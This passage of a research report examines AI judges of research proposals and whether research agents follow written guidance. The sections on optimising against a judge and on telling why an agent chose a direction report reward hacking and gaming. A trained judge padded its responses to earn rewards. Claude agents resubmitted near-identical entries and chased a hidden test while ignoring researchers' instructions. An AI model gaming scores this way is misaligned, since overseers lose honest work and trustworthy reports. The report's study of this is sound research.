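For each researcher, the program then adjusted the weights and looked for personal rules. It kept a rule only if it applied to at least five of the 15 comparisons, corrected at least one wrong prediction and made no correct prediction wrong, with each comparison left out in turn.

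### What the scores mean

Fan and colleagues used a measure called StrictPair, which counts a judge as correct only if it picks the right proposal in both orders of presentation. A judge that guesses separately each time is right in both orders 25% of the time. One that guesses once and sticks to its choice scores 50%, and one that always picks the first proposal scores zero. The final score also gives more weight to choices the researcher was sure of. A choice made with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.8, and one made with 60% confidence has 0.2.

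| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons placed in GPT-5.5's prompt | 0.479 |
| Written profile of the researcher in the prompt | 0.481 |
| Best competing method | 0.642 |
| Random starting weights and no hindsight, then 15 comparisons | 0.670 |
| Population formula with no personal data | 0.680 |
| Population formula with personal weights | 0.679 |
| Population formula with personal weights and rules | 0.693 |

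The full method did much better than putting the same 15 comparisons in a prompt, but part of its advantage comes from the measure. Swapping A and B only changes the sign of *U*, so the formula always picks the same option in either order, while a prompted model's choice can depend on the order. Random weights would therefore score about 0.5, and a prompted model whose choices were unrelated to the correct ones could score 0.25 or less.

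Personal data added only 0.013 on average, less than one of the 70 test pairs. Hindsight training may not have mattered much either, since the formula that began with random weights finished about two pairs behind. The experiment therefore supports scoring proposals on fixed criteria and combining the scores more than it supports using personal data or hindsight. This fits Dawes's view that experts go wrong mainly in combining what they observe, although here a model made the observations.

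Personal comparisons helped more when the starting point was worse. In a separate test with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the score rose from 0.538 without personal data to 0.648 after 13 comparisons, then fell to 0.613 after 15.

The averages also hide differences between researchers. Two of them judged the same ten test pairs and made opposite choices on five. A shared formula gives both researchers the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them whenever they disagree. The personal formulas predicted both researchers correctly on three of those five pairs. Across all ten pairs, switching from the shared formula to personal ones raised the number of correct predictions from four to eight for one researcher but lowered it from seven to six for the other. A personal judge may be worthwhile for a researcher whose choices often differ from everyone else's, and a laboratory could check this with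 a few held-back comparisons.

Fan and colleagues also tested the method with 20 researchers from several fields who were browsing proposals. They compared its ranking with one produced by the same model when prompted with the researcher's history. When the two rankings disagreed and the researcher engaged more with one of the proposals, that proposal came from the personal formula 68% of the time. Engagement meant opening, editing or adopting a proposal, so the trial measured immediate interest, not whether the research would succeed.

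### Citations and publication decisions

Other teams have avoided the shortage of expert comparisons by using existing records. *SciImpact* (2026), for example, builds pairs from seven signals of impact, including citations, patents, awards, media attention and downloads.

The largest of these efforts uses citations alone. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, and the one with significantly more citations was the right answer. They trained models to pick it from the titles, abstracts and dates, rewarding each correct prediction. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. The trained model also scored 83.1% on papers published after the training period.

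The models still improved by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs linked to the same academic and on pairs about closely matched topics, so they weren't just recognising famous authors. The 30-billion-parameter judge also picked the paper with better review scores from a machine learning conference 88.5% of the time, and the paper with more online attention 86.3% of the time.

Citation counts measure how often other authors mention a work, which makes them a poor guide to some of the decisions in this report. A flawed deception test that every laboratory uses would collect many citations, while a careful study that persuaded one laboratory to drop the test might collect very few. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that important papers can also be slow to gather citations, so a judge trained on recent counts may undervalue them.

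*TastyBench* measures how quickly a paper accumulates citations. According to *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post about the benchmark, it counts citations in fixed time windows, fits a straight line and ranks papers by the slope. Models close to the frontier did badly when they ranked pairs of papers from summaries. The post concludes that the models lack superhuman research taste, but adds that citation speed may be a flawed proxy. If it is, the models' poor predictions are weak evidence about their taste, and so are the good predictions by GPT-5.4 and the trained judges.

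Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations for a different reason. Citations build up over years and depend partly on where a paper appeared and whom its authors know, and they don't yet exist when a reviewer is deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. They trained judges on publication decisions instead. For each of eight social sciences, they sorted journals into four tiers and reduced published articles to short pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing. The judge had to predict the journal's tier from the pitch.

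Trained on about 2,100 to 5,600 examples per field, the best judge scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing. Training three models in all eight fields cost about $80 in fees and took 72 hours on one high-end processor.

In management, Gong and colleagues also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort the pitches. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches without a tied vote. The best trained judge was right on 59.2% of all 120. But that judge had learned from 4,479 pitches labeled with the correct tier, while the editors had seen no labeled examples. The result shows that the trained judge can predict where articles appear, which doesn't mean it is better at judging research.

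When Gong and colleagues kept only the 10% of predictions in which the judges were most confident, average accuracy across the fields rose to 94.6%. An agent could act on such predictions and send the rest to a person. The records used to train judges also go out of date. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent ones, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent records. The model trained on older articles put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier because journals had become more selective. Standards in alignment research may change even faster.

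### Experimental results

A judge can also learn from what happened when people tried an idea. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and labelled the one that did better on most of the benchmarks as the winner. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it picked the winner 77% of the time. Without the training, it did so about 52% of the time, even with the same tool.

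Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing (NLP) judged 45 of the pairs. A majority vote of five specialists on each topic was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the trained system was right on 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs. The specialists agreed with the majority in about three quarters of their individual judgments. Experts can evidently agree fairly often while doing no better than chance, which supports the earlier warning against treating agreement as a measure of accuracy.

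Wen and colleagues also tested the system on unpublished ideas, half of them generated by a model. It scored 63.6% (21 of 33 pairs), but 33 pairs are too few to be sure that it did better than 50%. Obtaining the true outcomes took researchers an average of 103.4 hours per idea.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, reached a similar score with a much smaller model. They collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks and predicted the winner of each pair on a single benchmark. Training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 20.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training.

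The starting figure of 20.1% looks worse than guessing because the judge had to give the right answer in both orders here too. If a model goes by position on a share *b* of the pairs and picks blindly but consistently on the others, its score is

$$\frac{1 - b}{2}$$

A model that goes by position on 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest would score 20%. So the untrained model probably didn't tend to prefer the worse method, and part of the gain from training came from learning to ignore the order. The trained models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time. But a model that guessed with perfect consistency would score only 50%, so the trained models also learned something about which methods win.

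Much of this knowledge seems specific to the subject. The trained model scored 63.4% on the test set that Wen and colleagues built. On 705 pairs from fields outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. An alignment lab therefore can't assume that a judge trained on other machine learning results will work on its own proposals.

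Three of these studies also found that judges trained to explain themselves did worse on the main test. GPT-4.1 scored 48% when Wen and colleagues trained it on its own written reasoning, compared with 77% when they trained it on the answers alone. In the management study, the judge that wrote out its reasoning scored 40.3%, while those trained directly on tiers scored at least 55%. Training judges to explain themselves lowered scores by about six points in Mule and colleagues' study, though their reasoning models did slightly better outside language processing. The citation judges, however, reason before answering and still score well. If the pattern holds for research proposals, a laboratory may have to choose between a more accurate verdict and one that comes with reasons an agent can use.

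### Which signals alignment research has

| Signal | What it rewards | Does it exist for alignment? | Cost of a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Attention from other authors | Yes, for published papers | Almost nothing |
| Publication decisions | What editors and reviewers accept | For some work | Almost nothing |
| Experimental results | A higher score on a benchmark | Only for outcome-gradable tasks | From half an hour of computing to over 100 hours of a researcher's time |
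| Expert preferences | What those experts value | A small set from TASTE | From 9 minutes to about an hour of expert time |

Publication decisions are harder to use as training data in alignment than in the social sciences because much alignment work never goes through a journal. For example, Baig and colleagues announced TASTE on Anthropic's research blog. Conference reviews cover some alignment papers, but a judge trained on them would learn what machine learning reviewers like.

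Results are plentiful where a program can score the work. For example, the agents' logs from the August study of alignment failures already contain thousands of possible comparisons between methods, and each attempt took about half an hour of training. A judge trained on these comparisons could save computing time by dropping weak methods early. The comparisons would not teach it whether the benchmark was worth improving, or how to detect lies that nobody had deliberately planted.

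For hard-to-verify work, the remaining option is expert preferences. The specialists who predicted experimental results took an average of 9.1 minutes per pair. At that speed, one expert could label 6,000 pairs in about 23 working weeks, but 720,341 pairs would take more than 50 years. Labels of the quality that TASTE required take longer. Its 92 pairs took about 90 hours of researchers' time, and at roughly an hour per pair, 6,000 pairs would take one person about three working years.

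Quick labels are cheaper but noisier. If labellers' mistakes are independent, the noise averages out and a judge can become more accurate than the people who trained it. The number of labels this takes is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{2A - 1}$$

where *A* is the rate at which two labellers agree. By this formula, one of TASTE's final labels, with 77% agreement, is worth about nine of the unfiltered ones, with 53%, which would more than justify the extra time. The estimate is rough, because 53% is hard to distinguish from 50%, and at 50% no number of labels would be enough. Collecting more labels also does nothing about a mistake that all the labellers share.

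### Agents that optimise against a judge

A judge that is accurate on ordinary proposals can still fail once agents start looking for proposals that it scores highly. Suppose its score is the proposal's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If an agent picks a proposal with a score of *S*, the quality to expect is

$$E[\text{quality}] = S \times \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_e}$$

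where $V_q$ and $V_e$ are the variances of quality and error. If the two variances are equal, a proposal that scores 1 is really worth 0.5 on average, and one that scores 3 is worth 1.5. The harder the agents search, the further the score overstates the quality, although in this simple case the best-scoring proposal is still the best choice.

Training makes the problem worse, because a judge's errors follow patterns that an agent can learn. Wen and colleagues looked for such patterns by having a language model suggest 500 features that their judge might favour. They tested the 289 features that the winning idea showed more strongly than the loser in 25% to 75% of pairs. For 34 features, the judge's accuracy dropped below 62% on pairs where the winner did not show the feature more strongly. For instance, the judge tended to favour complex and highly specialised ideas. This does little harm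 when people wrote the ideas without knowing about the judge, but an agent rewarded by the judge could learn to add complexity to everything it proposes.

Mule and colleagues trained a judge to reason by giving it a small reward for using the right format and a larger one for the right answer. The model stopped reasoning and still received the rewards. When the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated three or four sentences to make its responses longer. Another version, first trained on written examples, often justified its choice by calling one idea more recent, although the descriptions had no dates.

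Tong and colleagues used a citation judge to train a model that proposes follow-up research. For each paper, the model suggests several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The idea that wins most often therefore earns a high reward even if all the ideas are bad. A panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's in 81.5% of cases.

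This is weak evidence that the ideas improved, because no one carried them out and no researcher rated them. When Tong and colleagues used an untrained model as the judge, the result was still 73.0%, so most of the improvement over 50% did not depend on citation data. The judges and the panel were all language models, so they may favor the same kinds of ideas. In TASTE, models gave importance much more weight than researchers did in their choices, and a panel with that bias would favor ideas written to sound important.

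A laboratory can limit the damage by using a judge only to discard weak proposals, since agents that are not trained on the judge's scores have less chance to learn its errors. If the laboratory does train agents on those scores, it needs regular checks by experts, as with rubric rewards. The experts could compare the agents' latest proposals with earlier ones.

### A judge trained on alignment researchers

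No published judge appears to have been trained on alignment researchers' preferences. Baig and colleagues describe TASTE as the first benchmark of how well models evaluate AI safety research, and they used its labels for testing. They also put scored examples in some prompts, but this method is close to the one that scored 0.479 in the quantum study.

The quantum study suggests a low-effort first attempt. A model could score alignment proposals on several criteria, and a short formula could combine the scores using weights fitted to a researcher's comparisons between pairs of proposals. Refitting the weights could correct mistakes like the models' neglect of novelty in TASTE. At nine minutes a pair, 15 comparisons would take a researcher a little over two hours.

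The criteria would have to change, because algorithmic complexity matters little for a deception test. An alignment researcher would probably care more about whether an experiment could rule out the main rival explanation. The test pairs should also come from more people than the two who supplied most of TASTE's labels. A judge that did well on these pairs might still not help with other decisions. In an online discussion of the benchmark, a member of Baig and colleagues' team doubted that training models to do well on one hard-to-verify research benchmark would easily carry over to others. They suspected that models would already be much stronger if it did.

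## Whether agents follow the guidance they are given

Agents given a direction document, a set of critiques or a trained judge may still run the experiments they would have chosen anyway. Following guidance means acting as it requires, including in cases it does not mention. This requires the guidance to be in the model's context, which is the text the model can draw on at that moment. The agent must be able to restate the guidance, and the guidance must change what the agent chooses. In cases the guidance does not mention, the changes must be ones its author would agree with. Each of these conditions needs its own test, because an agent can restate a document perfectly and then ignore it.

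### A test for each condition

For example, the direction document for the debate project described above explained that larger juries had failed because jurors made the same mistakes, and it asked agents to find jurors whose mistakes differ.

A researcher can check whether the document is in context by reading the log of what the model received just before a decision. Agent software often lists skill files by title and leaves the agent to open them. In Kassis's small trial, the agent usually didn't. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a design for testing skill files, therefore compares agents that have no file, agents that receive the right file directly, and agents that must choose it from a library.

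The researcher can test whether the agent can restate the document by asking why larger juries failed. She should ask a copy of the agent, made by duplicating its conversation, because asking the original would remind it of the guidance in the middle of its work.

Testing whether the document changes choices takes more effort. The researcher can have the agent make the same decisions with and without it, but a stronger test is to swap in a document with the opposite priorities and see whether the choices reverse. Suppose the lead prefers simple first steps to ambitious projects. She collects 100 pairs of proposals, each with one of both kinds, and gets these invented results:

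| Document in context | Pairs where the agent picks the simple first step |
|---|---|
| Prefers simple first steps | 70 |
| None | 60 |
| Prefers ambitious projects | 55 |

The agent agrees with her on 70 pairs, which looks like good compliance, but it would have agreed on 60 without reading anything. If *D* is her document and *D′* the opposite one, the influence of the guidance is

$$P(\text{simple} \mid D) - P(\text{simple} \mid D')$$

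An agent that always followed its document would score 1 and an agent that ignored it would score 0. This one scores 0.15.

The opposite document should be something a sensible researcher could have written, like the two positions on jailbreak proposals in TASTE. An agent might reject a document that told it to skip baselines because that is bad science, and its refusal would be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary guidance. The two documents should also have the same length and layout. *SkillJuror* (2026) uses this kind of control for skill files, comparing versions of one file that keep the same task scope and agent obligations.

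The hardest thing to test is whether the agent chooses correctly in new cases. The lead has to decide a set of new cases before she sees the agent's answers, and some should be ones where the agent normally disagrees with her. For instance, someone might propose giving all nine jurors the same briefing notes. The document does not mention notes, but shared notes would make the jurors' mistakes more alike, so an agent that had understood the document would object.

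The lead's answers will vary too. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people who rated the same ideas twice were only moderately consistent. If the lead repeats 80% of her choices when asked again, the earlier equation for agreement and accuracy implies that about 89% of her recorded choices match her settled preference, so an agent that had learned that preference exactly would agree with the record in only about 89% of cases.

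### Context files for coding agents

Most of the controlled evidence comes from programming. Many software projects keep a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load at the start of a session. The file may describe how the code is organised, which tools to use and the project's conventions.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written guidance files for agents. Each agent did the tasks without a file, with the developers' file, and with a file written by a model. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the model-written files lowered it by 2, but both changes could easily be due to chance. The model-written files raised costs by 23% and the developers' files by up to 19%.

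The files changed what the agents did. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. This difference probably overstates the files' effect, because projects that mention uv tend to depend on it. But agents with a file also used project-specific tools more often, ran more tests and read more of the code, and this extra work accounts for the higher cost. The files did not make the agents more successful, so a trial that measured only success would have missed these changes.

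*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found the same pattern with newer models. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, attempted 17. Both agents attempted each task three times under every condition. The last column covers one project, a compiler whose context file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes.

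| Guidance | Claude: attempts passed | Codex: attempts passed | Claude: full test runs per attempt on the compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 59% | 3.7 |
| Whole file in the prompt | 56% | 57% | 2.4 |
| Files to read when needed | 56% | 53% | 1.7 |

With the warning, Claude more often ran only the tests it needed, and its average time on the compiler tasks fell from about 45 minutes to 34. Khatri noticed this only after the main analysis, and the comparison of test runs covers four tasks, so the finding needs to be replicated. The study found no effect on success, but this is weak evidence that the warning has none. Khatri calculates that a study of this size would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time, and that detecting a difference of 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

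*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a result like this can mean that the average effect is small, that gains on some tasks cancel losses on others, or that the trial was too small to detect an effect. Khatri's inspection of the near misses supports the first explanation. In one of them, the agent knew the rule it had to implement but connected the check incorrectly, a mistake that no description of the project would have prevented.

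How much time and output an agent uses may depend on the instructions in its context file. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that agents with a context file produced 20% less output on average and finished in 130 seconds instead of 163. An agent warned about slow tests saves time, while one told to test thoroughly takes longer. A direction document would both save and add experiments, since it lists dead ends but also demands stronger evidence.

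### Skill files and the amount of guidance

Skill files have done better than context files. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested several models on 87 tasks with and without skill files that people had selected. The files improved results on most tasks, though some models did worse on a few. The gains were smaller in software projects. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a trial in which skill files helped only a little and sometimes made results worse by conflicting with the project's own context.

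One likely reason for the difference is that a skill file can supply a procedure the model does not know, while a context file often describes code the agent can read for itself. Gloaguen and colleagues found that project overviews did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner, and they recommend including only instructions that are not available elsewhere in the project. A direction document's account of unpublished failed experiments meets this standard, because agents cannot find them in the literature.

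Success on a task also shows little about how much of a skill file the agent used. *Skill Coverage* (2026) measures which of the behaviours described in a file occurred in a run. Successful runs tended to include more of these behaviours, but an agent could still complete a task without using much of the file.

Adding guidance can make an agent less likely to follow all of it. If an agent follows each of 30 instructions 98% of the time, and its lapses are independent, it follows all 30 only about 55% of the time ($0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$). Long instructions may also distract from the task. *SoK* (2026), a survey of skills for agents, reports that focused files of moderate length raised success by 18.8 percentage points, while exhaustive ones lowered it by 2.9 points. *SoK* treats this as a hypothesis, because the files may have differed in more than length. Gloaguen and colleagues found no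 significant effect of length, but the longest developer-written file they tested had only about 2,000 words.

Splitting the guidance into many small files creates a different problem, because the agent has to find the right one. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) used a small language model to rank skill files by how well their descriptions matched a task. When the other files covered unrelated subjects, the right file came first 97.7% of the time in a library of five and 84.1% in a library of 100. When the other files were similar, the figures were 70.5% and 53.4%. The second pair is more relevant here because a laboratory's entries on debate would closely resemble one another, though a capable agent might choose better than the small model did.

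Agents are also more likely to lose track of an instruction in longer runs. If an agent had a 1% chance of losing track of an instruction at each decision and never recovered it, it would still be following the instruction after 100 decisions in only 37% of runs. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes similar problems in a system of six agents, built with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, that tried to take four research ideas from hypothesis to finished paper. Three of the ideas failed. The agents lost track of earlier material over long projects, and under pressure they drifted from their planned method. These were 2025 models and only four projects, so the list of failures is more useful than their frequency.

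### What carries over to research

The coding trials are good evidence that agents follow specific instructions such as "use this tool" or "do not run all the tests". An instruction to stop after 2,000 GPU-hours is similar, but "Prefer experiments that could rule out the main rival explanation" is different because the agent first has to work out what the rival explanation is, and a researcher reading the log can't simply count how often the agent complied.

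Success is also measured differently in coding and research. Whether a coding agent passes the hidden tests depends mostly on how well it programs, so guidance on conventions can't change the results much. Guidance for research agents is meant to change which experiments they choose. A small effect on coding test results could therefore accompany a large effect on research directions, or none. Research runs also last for days, while most of these coding tasks took minutes, so a research agent has more chances to lose track of what it is doing.

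### A research loop with one researcher's taste

The closest direct test comes from robotics. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a group of agents design and test controllers for a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a room full of obstacles. The agents trained each controller at one obstacle density and scored it at six, with success in more crowded rooms counting for more.

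Zhang and colleagues recorded one researcher's taste as a network of 54 statements with 79 links between them, such as one statement supporting or challenging another. The researcher supplied 12 of the statements directly, and the other 42 came from interviews run by a language model, with increasingly deep questions aimed at gaps in the network. Each statement has a reason and a confidence level. One high-confidence statement is "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me".

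Agents consulted this profile through a program called kkanbu when deciding what to search for in the literature, which experiment to run, what to examine in the results, and which open question to take up next. For each query, the program found statements that shared keywords with it, added statements up to two links away, and had a language model answer in the researcher's voice.

Zhang and colleagues ran the whole system once with the profile and once without. Each version worked on 11 lines of research in parallel.

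| | With the profile | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Completed experiments that refuted their own hypothesis | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best score for a trained controller | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Best score with a filter added after training | 92.4 | – |
| Experiments that adapted a controller after training | 5 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the profile changed what the agents explored but did not raise their scores overall. The filter, which alters the robot's commands when the robot is about to hit something, improved one controller's score from 87.5 to 92.4, but the agents without the profile trained a better controller. Zhang and colleagues report that kkanbu's numerical predictions were often wrong and that some of its boldest proposals were among the failures that used the most resources.

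The last row is the clearest sign of this. The profile names four places to look for improvement: the data, the structure built into the model, the training objective, and adaptation after training. Agents with the profile tried all four, but agents without it never tried adaptation after training. Only five of the 79 experiments did, however, and if those five had been distributed at random, all of them would have fallen in the larger group, the one with the profile, about 5% of the time. Some of the five also built on one another, so they were not independent. A different researcher ran each version, so the difference may be due to the researcher rather than the profile.

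Even if the profile led the agents to try adaptation after training, a much shorter text might have worked as well. The agents in both versions read a long shared document that included six principles of the researcher's approach, such as preferring a well-understood failure to a small gain. The document's list of permitted changes does not mention adaptation after training. One extra line about it might have led the agents to try it, just as a mention of uv led coding agents to use uv. Zhang and colleagues planned to test whether live answers work better than a fixed text by pasting parts of the profile into the agents' instructions in the comparison version. They never built that version, so their results don't show how well an ordinary direction document would do.

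They also credit kkanbu with carrying lessons between lines of research. Without kkanbu, agents identified the same flaw in the training data in seven separate lines before one of them acted on it. However, the profile was fixed before the run, so it contained none of these results. The lessons presumably reached kkanbu in the material that agents sent with their questions. If so, better sharing of records might have had the same effect.

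The planning records show that kkanbu proposed the filter, but the idea may have come from its underlying language model rather than from the researcher's 54 statements. Running the system again with an opposite profile would help to show which was the source. The study gives some evidence that recorded taste can change agents' choices. However, Zhang and colleagues did not compare kkanbu's answers with decisions the researcher had made independently, so the study does not test whether the new choices are the ones the researcher would have made.

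### Telling why an agent chose a direction

In August 2026, the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact published three case studies that show how hard it is to tell from transcripts what guided an agent. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on a task for about 16 hours, submitted a couple of hundred findings between them, and saw the scores on a shared leaderboard.

The team also ran check-ins by copying an agent's conversation mid-run and asking the copy what it was trying to achieve. Another model then scored the agent from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing what the researchers wanted).

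In one run, the agents taught a model bundles of associated concepts, such as the colour red, a dog and a triangle. The score rose steadily, and the researcher thought all the agents had stayed focused. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, another was optimising directly against the hidden test, and a third had submitted more than ten near-identical entries so that noise might give one of them a high score.

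In another run, agents had to install a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off in a model) that would survive further training. Their first methods already reached the maximum score, so they devised harder tests and improved their methods against those. They did the same when the team repeated the run. The team considers this its most successful run and suspects that the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise the score. But the agents' descriptions of their work became so hard to understand that the researchers had trouble verifying the work.

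The last task was to gather evidence that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, and to write a blog post arguing that they were. A language model scored the post. The agents noticed that the scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same post, so the text had barely changed after about 150 submissions. The researchers told them to do good science instead, but the agents prioritised the original instruction to maximise the score. In a repeat run, the researcher dismissed everything the agents had produced, and the check-ins then revealed some real work. The team notes that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged the gaming.

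The researchers' expectations misled them in both directions, and the check-ins are not fully reliable either. The team acknowledges that an agent can lie in them. A reader of the case studies objected that an agent's answer to a direct question depends partly on what it expects the questioner to want, and that asking whether it would behave differently without competition is a strong hint. The reader suggested comparing the answers with the hundreds of submissions, which record what the agents did.

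Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour fits several explanations. An agent that chooses a small experiment on correlated jurors may be following the direction document, saving compute or repeating a common design from the literature. To test whether the guidance affected the choice, a laboratory could copy the conversation from just before it, change one paragraph of the guidance in one copy and let both copies continue. Doing this for a small sample of important decisions would reveal more than asking the agent why it made them.

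### How guidance loses its effect

When a long run exceeds the amount of text a model can hold, agent software shortens the earlier conversation and may drop the guidance. Guidance that remains in context can also lose influence, because earlier work that Khatri cites found that models tend to make less use of material in the middle of a long prompt. The remedy is to supply the relevant entry at each important decision, as kkanbu did, instead of the whole document at the start. Restarting with a clean context can also help. After a restart, one of Arcadia Impact's agents stopped resubmitting old work and began collecting data.

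The agent went back to chasing the score as soon as it lost first place on the leaderboard, which forgetting cannot explain. The guidance conflicted with a measured score, and the agent followed the score. A commenter on the case studies described a similar conflict. He had Claude write a program that redraws images with polygons, told it that its true goal was to do well on images it had not seen, and warned it not to tune the program to the visible score. Claude did so anyway, and its last 13 submissions were the same algorithm with different random seeds.

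Part of the explanation may be that the agents read their instructions literally. The instructions also required 20 submissions, and an agent that had run out of ideas could meet that requirement only by submitting something anyway. Literal reading is sometimes right. In the robotics study, agents recorded a 2.6-point improvement as a failure because they had set a threshold of 3 before the experiment, which is how an honest test should work. A direction document should therefore mark which numbers are firm limits and which are rough guides.

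Guidance in the prompt does little to stop agents from chasing a score that updates every few minutes. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier version of their system, which had a written problem statement, kept making small refinements to its best controller. In the new version, agents had to write down a prediction and what would refute it before each experiment, and could not change either afterwards. These agents did not go back to refining the best controller, whether or not they had the taste profile. Other things had also changed between the versions, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the result is consistent with the August study of alignment failures, where a filter that blocked unsurprising proposals had a more lasting effect than a suggested starting point.

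Habits from training can also outweigh the written guidance. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* lists bias towards whatever was common in the training data as a recurring failure, and in TASTE many models gave weight to how well a proposal answered its question even though the instructions had told them not to. An agent with such a habit may restate the guidance correctly at any point in the run, so reminding it would not help much. The swap test would reveal the habit, because the agent's choices would stay the same under both documents. Showing the agent similar cases with opposite verdicts might work better than repeating the rule more forcefully.

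An agent might also understand the guidance but deliberately ignore it while appearing to comply. These tests could miss that if the agent recognised them as tests.

### Guidance in the prompt or in the model

If written guidance can't overcome a model's habit, a laboratory can try to train the guidance into the model. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), from Inherent Laboratories, describes Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model trained to handle research problems that leave many details open. Faraday directs a coding agent that runs GPT-5.5, which Faraday's developers believe is nearly 200 times larger. The pair did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 alone, which suggests that training can put some research judgment into a small model that supervises a stronger one. But replications have a published result to aim for, and the comparison doesn't show whether good written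 advice would have helped GPT-5.5 as much.

Results on predicting preferences and outcomes also suggest that training works better than written guidance, but the evidence has similar gaps. Training greatly improved GPT-4.1's predictions of experimental results, but the untrained model was given no written account of what makes a method win. In the quantum study, a fitted formula beat a prompt containing the same comparisons, but the scoring favoured the formula, and fitting a few weights is very different from retraining an agent. Written guidance has also had some success, as with the rubric in TASTE.

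Training the guidance into a model has practical advantages for long runs, because the guidance takes up no space in the context and the software can't drop it when shortening a conversation. But nobody can read the guidance in that form or correct a single sentence of it. To run the swap test, a laboratory would have to train a second model on the opposite preferences. Mistakes are also harder to trace, because a bad choice could come from the expert's judgment, the examples that represented it, or the training itself.

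Guidance trained into an agent also goes out of date, and updating it means training the agent again. In the study of people who rated ideas twice, fitting an AI system to their first ratings produced gains that disappeared once the researchers accounted for changes in the ratings. But the importance people gave to qualities such as novelty stayed stable. If that holds for alignment researchers, a laboratory could train agents on a researcher's general priorities and keep particular verdicts, failed experiments and current standards of evidence in documents that she can revise the same day.

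## Whether agents will need recorded human judgment

Recording judgment takes time from people who have little to spare, so a laboratory needs a reason to do it now. The argument for recording rests on four premises:

1. Agents will still lack this judgment when their labour becomes plentiful.
2. Experts' judgment is better than what agents would use instead.
3. What experts record today will still hold for later models and new results.
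4. Recording costs less than asking experts when a question comes up.

A record of experts' judgment is unnecessary if agents will soon choose well by themselves, and harmful if experts choose worse than agents. Even a sound record can be a waste of time if it goes out of date in a few months or if a short conversation would have done the same job. Each of these problems arises for some decisions but not others, so a laboratory has to ask which decisions have none of the four.

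### Designing experiments on a fixed problem

The best evidence that agents are acquiring research judgment comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark released in October 2026. *TasteVal* compared 20 models with human experts at designing experiments and interpreting the results on eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist adversarial prompts.

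The model under test only describes experiments. A separate agent running Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it on a single processor and reports back, so the model's own programming skill matters little. The cycle repeats until the model has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers, at least two for each task, who worked through the same coding agent under the same limits. They first paid the researchers to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

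The main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$M = \frac{\text{processor time the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{processor time the model needs to reach the same score}}$$

If the expert took all 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier *M* is 2. If the model never reaches the expert's score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the expert passed that score after 10 hours, *M* is 10/40, or 0.25.

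Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one task, but excluding that task from the experts' results too barely changes the result. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify, with scoring that usually takes less than ten minutes. To see how much this helped the models, they withheld the scores and the scoring method from them on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had the scores while they worked, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who also lacked them.

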